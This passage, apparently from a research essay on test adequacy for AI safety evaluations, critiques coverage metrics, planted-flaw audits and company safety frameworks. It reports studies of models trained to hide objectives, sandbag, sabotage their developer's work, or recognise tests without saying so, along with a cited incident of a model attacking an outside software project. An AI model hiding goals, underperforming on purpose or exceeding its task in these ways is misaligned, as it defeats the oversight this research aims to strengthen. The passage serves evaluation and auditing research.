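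NLC fails even on the four-neuron example. With only prompts 1 and 3, NLC is 0.56. Adding the rewording lowers it to 0.42, while neuron coverage and top-1 coverage both stay at 0.5. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, adding texts that made a model fail never raised NLC.

NLC+, the version that ignores any test that would lower the score, can give the same tests different scores depending on their order. A set has no order, so a function of a test set can't depend on how the tests are arranged, and NLC+ therefore isn't an adequacy measurement in Zhu and Hall's sense. On Llama 2, it also scored 2,500 texts from one category at 0.557 and 5,000 texts from the same category at 0.551.

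Always running the tests in alphabetical order would make NLC+ a function of the test set, but not a monotonic one. In the earlier example with one neuron, the tests that produced ±10 scored 100 on their own. If the ±5 tests come first alphabetically, adding them lowers the score to 62.5.

A better fix is to define the score as the highest NLC of any subset of the tests. This score doesn't depend on the order of the tests, and adding tests can't lower it because all the old subsets are still available. But 1,000 prompts have about 10³⁰¹ subsets, so a tester could only estimate the score, and it would still have no maximum to aim for.

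If a coverage score uses only the activations from reading a prompt, as RACC's does, running the prompt 100 times gives the same coverage as running it once. The tester therefore needs another rule for deciding how many times to run it.

### Unreachable neurons and scores that fill up too soon

Neuron D never activates in the example. If no prompt can activate it, neuron coverage can't exceed 0.75, and no test set is adequate under a rule that requires full coverage. Unreachable code causes the same problem in software testing. Testers could leave out such neurons, but nobody can try every prompt to find out which ones they are.

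RACC can have this problem too. When top-k feature coverage counted only the strongest direction, the score was 1/64 for every test set tried on one model. The same direction was always the strongest, whether the prompts were harmful, harmless or jailbreaks. Some prompt might make another direction the strongest, but a developer who required even 10% coverage might never find enough such prompts.

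In other settings, full coverage is too easy to reach. On Qwen 2.5, plain harmful requests alone brought both safety feature coverage and pairwise coverage to about 1. A developer who used either measure as a stopping rule could therefore stop testing without trying any jailbreaks.

Storage and data requirements can also make an adequate test set unattainable. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the activations for 8,000 prompts. They rejected several criteria as impractical because these require each neuron's range of activation over all the training data.

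### Changing the weights without changing the answers

The earlier rescaled-neuron example showed that basic neuron coverage can change when the model's behaviour doesn't. Top-1 coverage and NLC have the same defect. Suppose someone doubles neuron B's activations and halves its outgoing weights to compensate. This makes B the strongest neuron on all three prompts, so top-1 coverage falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The same change raises NLC from 0.42 to 0.62.

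The scale of neuron activations varies widely between models. Zhou and colleagues set the neuron coverage threshold at 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 50 for their four models. Adjusting the threshold is fine, but a developer who can choose it after seeing the results can use it to get the coverage they want.

RACC handles some rewritings of a model correctly. If someone rotates the space of activations and adjusts the weights to match, the 64 directions rotate too and the scores stay the same. But RACC's default thresholds are fixed numbers. In Llama, Vicuna and Qwen, each block starts by scaling its input to a standard size, so doubling all the activations passed between blocks has practically no effect on the model's answers. The doubling would still double every prompt's scores, and more of them would pass the threshold of 5.

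Another version, AdaRACC, sets the thresholds from the activations of the 100 harmful prompts. This mostly solves the problem, because the thresholds double too. But AdaRACC keeps each threshold within fixed limits, so a large enough change of scale would still affect the result.

All these criteria can satisfy antiextensionality, though sometimes for a bad reason. If adequacy requires top-1 coverage of 0.5, the three prompts are adequate before someone rescales neuron B and inadequate afterwards. Because the two networks give identical answers, this difference satisfies Weyuker's axiom, but the rescaling is no reason to test more.

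The repaired version of the axiom requires extra tests when an intervention shows that recognising a test changes the behaviour in question. None of these scores involves an intervention. A test set could have perfect RACC coverage even if every prompt in it were obviously a test.

### Concepts nobody listed

RACC's directions come from the prompts its users initially choose. Suppose those prompts produce the activations in the four-neuron table. Neuron D is 0 on all of them, so none of the directions includes it. If a later prompt raised D to 10, all six scores would be the same as if D had stayed at 0. Even cluster boundary coverage, which is meant to reward unusual prompts, would not reflect the change, because it measures distance only along the listed directions. Basic neuron coverage would at least count D as activated.

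The gap could be very large. Vicuna-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions at each layer, so 64 directions leave out 4,032. Most of these presumably have little to do with safety, but we don't know which ones matter.

One of the paper's experiments illustrates the problem. The researchers found the directions using only two of ORBench's ten categories of harm, then scored sets of 100 prompts. Compared with sets from the same two categories, sets that replaced one category with a new one scored 10% lower on average, and sets that replaced both scored 25% lower. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts, but it also means that a tester who explores an unlisted kind of harm gets less credit than one who stays within the list.

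Adding more categories helps only with dangers that somebody has thought of. It also may not help with agents, because the starting prompts are all harmful requests. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, it was working on a legitimate cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute had assigned. A list of harmful requests might contain nothing that resembles an agent exceeding its instructions.

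Some newer tools don't need a list. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the activations encoded a belief that the model was being tested, but the output didn't mention it.

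This method can find a concept that no tester thought to look for, but it doesn't give a coverage score because there is no complete list of concepts to divide by. The descriptions can also be wrong, since training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthfulness. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

A complete list would require a nearly full account of how the model works. Anthropic's interpretability team used to make that its main goal, by trying to break models down into understandable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, and that a complete account has proved difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

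The need for internal evidence is growing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into words, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

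For now, evidence from a model's internals can support a claim that a particular thought or concept was present in a particular test, especially if a second method gives the same result, but not a claim that the tests have covered everything inside the model that matters for safety.

Low coverage of a known concept is a good reason to write more tests. For example, if a test set never activates the direction for self-harm, it probably contains too little about self-harm. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the test set is adequate, because it depends on the list of concepts, the thresholds and the layers that the tester chose. A developer who reports high coverage should publish all three, along with the prompts used to find the directions.

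## Judging a test by the faults it finds when faults are planted

Planting faults in a system and counting how many the tests find is a more direct check than measuring coverage, because a test set with high coverage can still miss faults. For ordinary software, this is called mutation testing. Testers make many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a swapped comparison sign or a different constant. A test set is mutation adequate if every mutant that can behave differently from the original does so on at least one test.

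### Three mutants of the ticket program

The faulty ticket program gives free entry if the visitor's age is at most 6 and charges everyone else $10. The table shows what it and three mutants charge.

| Version | Age 3 | Age 6 | Age 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Mutant A: free if the age is less than 6 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Mutant B: charges $11 instead of $10 | $0 | $0 | $11 |
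| Mutant C: free if the age is less than 7 | $0 | $0 | $10 |

The ages 3 and 30 exercise both branches, but they distinguish only mutant B from the original. Mutant A differs only at age 6, so the tester has to include that age to detect it. Mutant C never differs from the original, because the museum records ages in whole years. Testers call such a mutant equivalent and leave it out of the count. The ages 3 and 30 therefore score 1 out of 2, and the ages 6 and 30 score 2 out of 2.

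Testing the program with a six-year-old's age also exposes its real fault. The original charges $0 and mutant A charges $10, and a tester who checks the specification will find that $10 is correct.

This version of the method, which compares outputs, is called strong mutation testing. Weak mutation testing only requires the mutant's internal state to differ from the original program's. Staats and colleagues treat both as the same criterion with different oracles. By their definition, a test set T and an oracle o are adequate together if, for every mutant m, some test t in T makes o report a fault in m.

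Suppose a programmer corrects the ticket program, and a tester makes two mutants of the corrected version. One lets six-year-olds in free again and the other charges $11. Testing the ages 6 and 30 exposes both mutants if the oracle checks each price against the correct one. If the oracle only checks that the price is $0 or $10, no set of ages will expose the first mutant.

Mutation testing assumes that programmers make small errors, so a faulty program is usually close to a correct one. It also assumes that tests that catch small errors catch large ones too. The members' discount shows how the second assumption can fail. Tests with a five-year-old non-member, a six-year-old non-member and a 30-year-old member are enough to expose a change to the age limit, the prices or the discount. But none of these tests uses a young member, so they miss the fault that charges a young member minus $2.

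### Language models with planted flaws

The counterpart for AI is a model, often called a "model organism", that researchers have trained to have a known flaw. They give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, or whether there is one.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective. The paper's own collection has four models for each of 14 flaws, which range from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests.

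The UK AI Security Institute studied "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do by underperforming on tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team prepared five models and another tried to identify which were underperforming. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar game that Anthropic ran with models trained to sabotage the company's own work.

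| Experiment | Flawed models | Benign models | Auditors and access | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 1 | 0 | Four human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | Not measured |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 2 | 3 | One team with 160 person-hours and the models' weights, but no training allowed | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 2 | 3 | The same team with 80 more person-hours, training allowed | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
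| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 | 2 | One person with two hours and an automated agent's results | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | 0 | An automated agent that could chat with the model, usually with one extra tool | In 35.5% of runs with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Not measured |

The sandbagging results were poor. In the first phase, the auditors were more than 90% confident that each benign model was underperforming. They recommended deploying only one of the five models, and it was one of the two that were underperforming. Labelling all five as underperforming without testing them would have classified two correctly, as many as the team did in the second phase.

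Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both underperforming models, although the team ran out of time to try this on one of them during the game. But training sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been made to underperform. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and so few models can't establish a detection rate. In an earlier trial with five simpler models, reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly worked, so the rate also depends on how hard the other team tries.

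Anthropic's result shows why Staats and colleagues were right to judge tests and oracle together. The automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, but its scores and summary report clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations, and the averages hid it. The human auditor found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores, so the same tests exposed all three saboteurs when a person judged the results.

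Whether a test finds a planted fault also depends on how much effort goes into the search. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an automated investigator found the hidden objective from the Marks experiment 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

Sheshadri and colleagues' agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. The most effective tool used a second model to write many varied prompts. Tools that read activations helped with some models. For example, the agent discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in 14 of 16 when it also had descriptions of the model's activations. But these tools made the agent slightly worse on average with the models that researchers had trained most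 thoroughly not to confess.

### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

A detection rate for planted flaws is useful only if we can learn something from it about natural ones. There is good evidence that planting a flaw can leave traces that make it easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. It compared each model's activations before and after fine-tuning, using ordinary web text unrelated to the subject. An agent given this comparison worked out the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models, while an agent without it did so for 39%, even with ten times as many exchanges with the models.

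Broad training to turn a model into a chat assistant left few or no such traces, so a natural flaw that emerges from months of varied training might be much harder to find this way. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) similarly found that the changes fine-tuning made to behaviour were concentrated in a small part of the difference between the old and new weights. Minder and colleagues mostly removed the traces by making the training data more varied, though some models then learned the false facts less well.

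Anthropic's saboteurs were easy to catch for other reasons. Nobody had trained them to hide, and they sometimes stated their aim in their private reasoning. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

However, planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models trained to follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On average, these models kept only 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality. Some had learned to answer with a single word, so they gave no explanation when an auditor asked for one. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules with a different training method and recovered much of the lost quality.

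They also tested the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, on 19 models with harmless planted quirks. It revealed the quirks better in models that had stayed closer to the original. Its success correlated with the models' scores on a general knowledge test at 0.76. This is only a correlation across 19 small models, but it suggests that testing a tool on damaged models can make it look worse than it is.

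Deliberate underperformance may also be easier to detect when it arises naturally than when it is planted. In *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, Taylor and colleagues at the AI Security Institute point out that a genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform, and auditors might notice that reasoning. The institute's models had learned to underperform directly, without needing to reason about it. But a model that does reason about it, they add, could be harder to catch if it adapts to the auditors' methods.

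The detection rate for planted flaws can therefore be higher or lower than the rate for natural ones, and the direction of this bias seems to depend on the tool as well as the flaw. A developer can't treat the first rate as an upper or lower limit on the second.

### Which flaws to plant

Even if each planted flaw were realistic, the collection might not represent the flaws that matter. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent the results of a standard set of automated tests, most of which were designed to detect sabotage in high-stakes situations. The table shows how having these results affected the agent's search for two of the 14 planted flaws.

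| Planted flaw | Found by chat alone | Found with the standard tests' results |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information when users might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

The standard tests would look harmful if the collection contained only the first flaw, and excellent if it contained only the second. An average over both flaws would show almost no difference.

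The full collection also includes a model that gets peppier during a conversation and one that defends the dignity of inanimate objects. Nothing in it resembles Claude Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project. An average that counts every flaw equally is a poor guide to whether an audit would catch the dangerous ones. Developers should therefore plant more of the most harmful flaws and report the results for each kind.

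Developers could also give auditors an old model with a natural flaw that was discovered after its release, and see whether the auditors find it. This avoids the artificial traces that planting leaves, but auditors may already have heard about a famous incident. Flaws that somebody has discovered are also probably easier to find than those that nobody has.

### A planted flaw that never shows

In ordinary software, equivalent mutants cause the same problem as unreachable code. Counting them makes the criterion fail applicability, but testers who want to exclude them may not know whether a mutant survived because it is equivalent or because their tests are weak.

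A similar problem occurs when researchers try to plant a flaw in a language model and the training doesn't work, or the flaw appears only in a situation that can never arise. No behavioural test can find such a flaw. But the researchers know what they tried to plant, so they can check that the flaw is real before the audit begins. Taylor and colleagues required each underperforming model to be capable of scoring at least ten percentage points higher on at least one task. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model on 50 scenarios and confirmed that it showed its flaw more often than the original model did.

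Tests that examine a model's internals can also detect the training used to plant a fault rather than the fault itself. Suppose researchers train a model on documents that describe it as a saboteur, but it never sabotages anything. A probe might still flag it because the documents left traces in its activations. Counting this as a success would reward the auditor for noticing the training, so the model belongs among the benign ones, where flagging it counts as a false alarm. Anthropic's game had a partial safeguard of this kind, because one of the two benign models had also been trained on documents about Claude, based on the company's constitution for it.

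### The criterion and the axioms

For ordinary programs, mutation adequacy does well against the axioms once testers exclude equivalent mutants and drop the requirement that the program pass its tests. The score is the share of mutants on a fixed list that the tests expose, so it satisfies all five of Zhu and Hall's axioms. It also satisfies antiextensionality for a good reason, since the ticket program with the hand-typed price table needs far more tests to expose every mutant than the one with a single cutoff.

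In an audit of language models, an auditor who runs no tests and accuses every model will find 100% of the planted flaws. Judging audits by that percentage therefore violates the axiom that the empty test set is inadequate. A limit on false alarms would prevent this but conflict with monotonicity, because adding tests could push an adequate audit over the limit. If each test has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a benign model, ten tests will flag about 10% of benign models and 100 tests will flag about 63%.

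A better solution is to count a flaw as found only if the auditor produces evidence from a test. An auditor with no tests then finds nothing, and adding tests can't take away evidence the auditor already has. Taylor and colleagues used a rule like this, with a referee who scored the evidence behind each accusation. The false alarm rate still matters, but developers should report it separately, just as they report passing separately.

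In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, giving the agent another tool sometimes lowered its success rate. For example, the rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when the agent was given the results of the standard tests. This doesn't violate monotonicity, because the agent had a fixed budget and ran fewer of its own tests when it used the new tool. In runs where it read the summaries of those results, it questioned the model only about a third as often.

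Here too, adequacy applies only to a particular version of a system. Most of Sheshadri and colleagues' results come from Llama 3.3 70B, and an audit that works on it may not work on a frontier model. Anthropic planted its flaws in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its results are better evidence about audits of Claude. Ideally, a developer would plant flaws in copies of the model it intends to release.

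### What a minimum detection rate would justify

As with the red-teaming campaigns that Kaur considered, the value of a clean audit depends on how the audit treats benign models as well as flawed ones. If it flags a share d of flawed models and a share f of benign ones, a clean result multiplies the odds that a model is flawed by

(1 − d)/(1 − f).

With d = 58% and f = 20%, this is about 0.53, so a clean audit roughly halves the odds. In the second phase of the sandbagging game, d was 1/2 and f was 2/3, which gives 1.5, so taken at face value, a clean result from that team would have been a reason to trust a model slightly less.

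Anthropic's result shouldn't be taken at face value, because the samples were so small. Its auditor found all three saboteurs, but an auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would do this 5% of the time. The auditor raised no false alarms on two benign models, which leaves a 95% upper bound of 78% on the false alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that an audit catches at least 90% of flawed models, auditors would have to find the flaw in 29 out of 29 separate cases. Running an agent 16 times on one model shows how reliably it finds that flaw, but gives little evidence of how reliably it would find another.

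A minimum rate should also apply separately to each method of planting flaws. Averaged over all the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The groups had the same 14 flaws and differed only in how the researchers had trained the models. A developer who had to reach 50% could pass by choosing the easiest group.

If a developer's auditors found 29 of 29 planted saboteurs, with few false alarms, the developer could reasonably claim that the audit catches most sabotage of the kinds it planted. The result wouldn't support a claim that the audit has a 90% chance of catching natural sabotage, or any claim about flaws that nobody thought to plant. Falling short of the minimum should have firmer consequences. If auditors miss most of the planted saboteurs, the developer shouldn't cite a clean audit as evidence that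 its model isn't a saboteur. It might argue that natural sabotage is easier to catch, but it would need separate evidence.

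## Whether existing evaluation frameworks have these properties

A developer could commit in advance to a minimum detection rate or some other condition that its tests must meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains no such condition. In version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

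Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its evaluations of each model, the results, and its reasoning about the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment". So Anthropic has a duty to test and a procedure for deciding whether it has assessed the risk well enough, but no adequacy criterion.

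Defining C as true when two named people both sign would not make it an adequacy criterion, because an adequacy criterion has to give the same answer whenever the system, claim, tests, oracle and effort are the same. The two executives might sign in the month a competitor launches a new model and refuse in another month. The policy allows for something like this. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those of other developers' models, though if this comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must also approve. The comparison may be a good reason to release a model, but it isn't evidence that the tests were thorough.

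### Exact thresholds, inexact tests

Anthropic defines some dangers much more precisely than the tests for them. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. The new speed must be double both the expected speed and the fastest speed that developers sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

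In the policy's worked example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of AI grows ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). This claim is unusually clear for the field, but Anthropic doesn't specify which measurements would establish it or how precise they must be.

The policy comes closest to an adequacy criterion in its plans for models that pass this threshold. Anthropic intends to improve its internal red-teaming until its staff are better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting them. Anyone with the results could check this condition. But the condition depends on how good the participants are, so a company could meet it by paying smaller rewards.

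Suppose a model has 50 jailbreaks, of which the staff find ten and the outsiders find five. The staff win on the count but miss 40 jailbreaks. The overlap between the two lists would be more informative than the score. If only one jailbreak is on both lists, the staff found one of the outsiders' five. If the two groups search independently, this suggests that the staff found about a fifth of all the jailbreaks, so the estimated total is 10 × 5/1 = 50. If four are on both lists, the estimate is 10 × 5/4, or about 12. Both estimates are probably too low, because some jailbreaks are harder for everybody to find.

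### The policy against the repaired properties

The table compares version 3.4 of the policy with the properties as amended in earlier sections.

| Property | In the policy? | What the policy provides |
|---|---|---|
| States the claim and its assumptions | Partly | Thresholds and written reasoning, but no required list of assumptions |
| Keeps adequacy apart from passing | Partly | Separate questions for outside reviewers, but a joint decision by executives |
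| Monotonicity | Not stated | No rule about when to stop or which results to keep |
| Responds to internals and evaluation awareness | Partly | A plan to use interpretability at the highest threshold |
| Retests after a change | Partly | Regular reports, with extra ones for riskier models |
| Checks the oracle | Not stated | No error rates for judges or monitors |
| Measures power to find faults | Partly | A plan to attack its own audit methods, but no minimum detection rate |

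On the first property, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that its AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Taken literally, this is a claim that something will never happen, which no finite set of tests can establish, so the argument must rely heavily on assumptions. Anthropic promises to publish its reasoning, and careful readers may be able to extract the assumptions from it, but a list of them would be easier to check.

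The policy satisfies the second property better in external review than in internal decisions. External reviewers are asked whether a Risk Report contains enough information to assess the risks, and separately whether they disagree with its conclusions. A reviewer can therefore answer that the risk is probably low but the evidence is insufficient. Anthropic's executives, by contrast, decide in a single step on the adequacy of the assessment and the plans for release.

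Monotonicity can't really apply to a policy without an adequacy criterion, but two of its conditions still could: that testers keep every result and that they choose their stopping rule in advance. Anthropic's commitment to document its evaluations and their results for each model comes close to the first, though it doesn't promise to include abandoned or repeated runs.

Anthropic says in the policy that it can't guarantee it will always meet its own recommendations on misalignment, partly because models may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing". For models past the research threshold, it plans alignment assessments that make meaningful use of interpretability, along with adversarial red-teaming of its audit methods. The red-teaming could reveal how often an audit misses a planted fault, and would indirectly expose a bad judge. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to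 run extra tests if it finds that recognising a test changes what a model does.

The rules on retesting are more detailed. Besides its regular reports, Anthropic will publish an analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Fine-tuning that destroys a model's refusals but leaves its abilities intact, as happened in the SafeTune experiments, wouldn't trigger this rule. If the risk from a model used only inside the company increases significantly, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis. This second rule covers changes in what a model is inclined to do, but it applies only once the company has found the increase.

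Anthropic may also analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. This is close to the requirement that old results count for a new version only if there is evidence that the difference between versions doesn't matter, and it is probably the policy's best provision on this point.

Safeguards can change without anyone intending it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, and retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon. Any assessment from those months that assumed the classifiers were working properly overstated how well the deployed system was protected.

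### What twelve companies have promised

Other developers have similar documents, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score predates version 3 of its policy, which it adopted in February 2026.

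The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. The overall figure was 54%.

| Area | Median score | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another, since other industries have long had risk officers and auditors. Copying would help least with analysing and evaluating risks, which depends most directly on testing.

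These scores measure companies' written commitments. The researchers gave credit for making a commitment, regardless of its quality, and they acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its documents. A company could therefore score well and run poor evaluations, or the reverse. Still, some of the missing commitments matter a lot for adequacy.

The most important property is a risk tolerance, meaning the highest probability of a given harm that a company will accept. Every company scored below 25% on this, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Without a tolerated rate, nobody can work out how many tests are enough. If a company said it would accept one serious failure in 100,000 tasks, an outsider could calculate that demonstrating this rate takes about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, and ask whether the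 company had run them.

The researchers want companies to pair each measure of risk with a measure of how well the safeguards work. For instance, if a model scores above some level on a test of bioweapons knowledge, its filter would have to block a specified share of attacks. Setting both numbers in advance makes it easy to separate whether the evaluation was adequate from whether the filter passed, because the company first shows that it measured the filter well enough and then reports the result.

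Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. A framework that lists only known dangers has the same weakness as a coverage score based on a fixed list of concepts.

Governments have started to build on these documents. A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the accompanying Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. New York's RAISE Act also draws on company frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

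The California law fines developers for breaking their own commitments, so it is only as strict as those commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can comply without pausing. The law could even discourage exact commitments, because a violation is much harder to prove against a developer that promised "appropriate testing" than against one that promised 300,000 trials and ran 200,000.

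### What the benchmarks add

A company with an excellent framework still needs good tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and sorts them by the kind of risk each one tests for.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks with predefined tests | 170 |
| Anticipated risks that researchers don't yet fully understand | 33 |
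| Problems documented elsewhere but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
| Entirely unforeseen risks | 2 |

The last row is small partly because it is hard to write a benchmark for something nobody has foreseen. The third row's small size is harder to excuse, because that row includes the well-known tendency of models to perform worse on data unlike their training data, which a developer needs to know about before applying test results to real use.

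Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark come with a list of the risks it covers and those it leaves out. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) state such limits explicitly. A tester who uses one of the others has to guess what claim the results support. The LEST researchers had a similar problem when they tried to match benchmark prompts to developers' safety claims.

Of the same 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests that a model passes, and typically give no estimate of uncertainty. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their severity scale. The other 22 leave the scale to the benchmark's designers or to a language model, or give no explanation.

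To make pass rates more useful, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

They illustrate this with refusal rates for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The last column of the table is recalculated from their inputs because their own results for violence and sexual content are correct only if the two prevalences are swapped.

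| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The model's refusal rate is lowest for violence, but the calibrated frequency of unrefused requests is nearly six times as high for sexual content as for violence. Multiplying each category's frequency by how much harm a failure does would produce the cost-weighted failure rate that Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos used for ordinary software, and could easily make self-harm or violence the worst category.

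The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts in the same category. This uniformity hypothesis is doubtful, since rewording a single prompt can change the result enormously, but a developer could at least test it by running a sample of the real requests.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is much more specific than its policy. In its section on misalignment, Anthropic argues through eight numbered claims, several of which have numbered parts. Three of the claims are:

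- Claim 1: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- Claim 3: severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely.
- Claim 6: if such misalignment does exist, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

The sixth claim is weaker than the third. Anthropic argues that safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it already knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in particular contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has unknown aims that affect it in every context. The argument therefore needs good evidence either that no such model exists or that such a model couldn't do much.

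Anthropic offers four reasons to think that no such model exists: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the particular training these models received, and its alignment assessment. It says each reason makes this kind of misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely". The combined strength of the four reasons depends on whether they could all be wrong together. If each cuts the odds of misalignment threefold and they are independent, together they cut the odds by a factor of 81, but if they share a weakness, the reduction could be little more than threefold. For example, if models from several generations have recognised their tests, both the experience with earlier models and the new assessment are weaker evidence than they appear.

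Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed with Anthropic's low rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They were relying on something close to the first of the three claims, and they said the section was "far from adequate" to confidently rule out misalignment.

This criticism depends on distinguishing whether an evaluation is adequate from whether a model passes it. Anthropic's models had in effect passed, since neither the company nor its reviewers concluded that they posed a high risk. The reviewers criticized how much the evidence could show. A framework that covered only whether a model was safe enough to release could not have recorded that criticism.

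Their criticism also depends on which claim the evidence is meant to support. The same evidence can be adequate for "these models probably won't cause a catastrophe" and inadequate for "these models aren't misaligned". To see why this matters, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the product of three probabilities: that a model is misaligned, that it could cause a catastrophe if it were, and that the safeguards would fail to stop it. If these are 10%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.05%. If the next model is much more capable and the second probability rises to 50%, the risk becomes 2.5%, fifty times higher, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned.

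A safety argument that relies on limited capabilities therefore goes out of date quickly. METR's agreement applied to Anthropic's models as of July 2026, and it gives little support to the same argument for any stronger model. This makes retesting after a change unusually important, and evidence about models' inclinations has to improve before models become too capable for the argument to hold.

The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If those methods would also give most dangerous models a "low" rating, the rating is weak evidence, just as a clean audit is weak evidence if the audit misses most planted flaws. Nobody knows how often the methods would give a dangerous model a "low" rating, and the only obvious way to find out is to apply them to models with planted faults.

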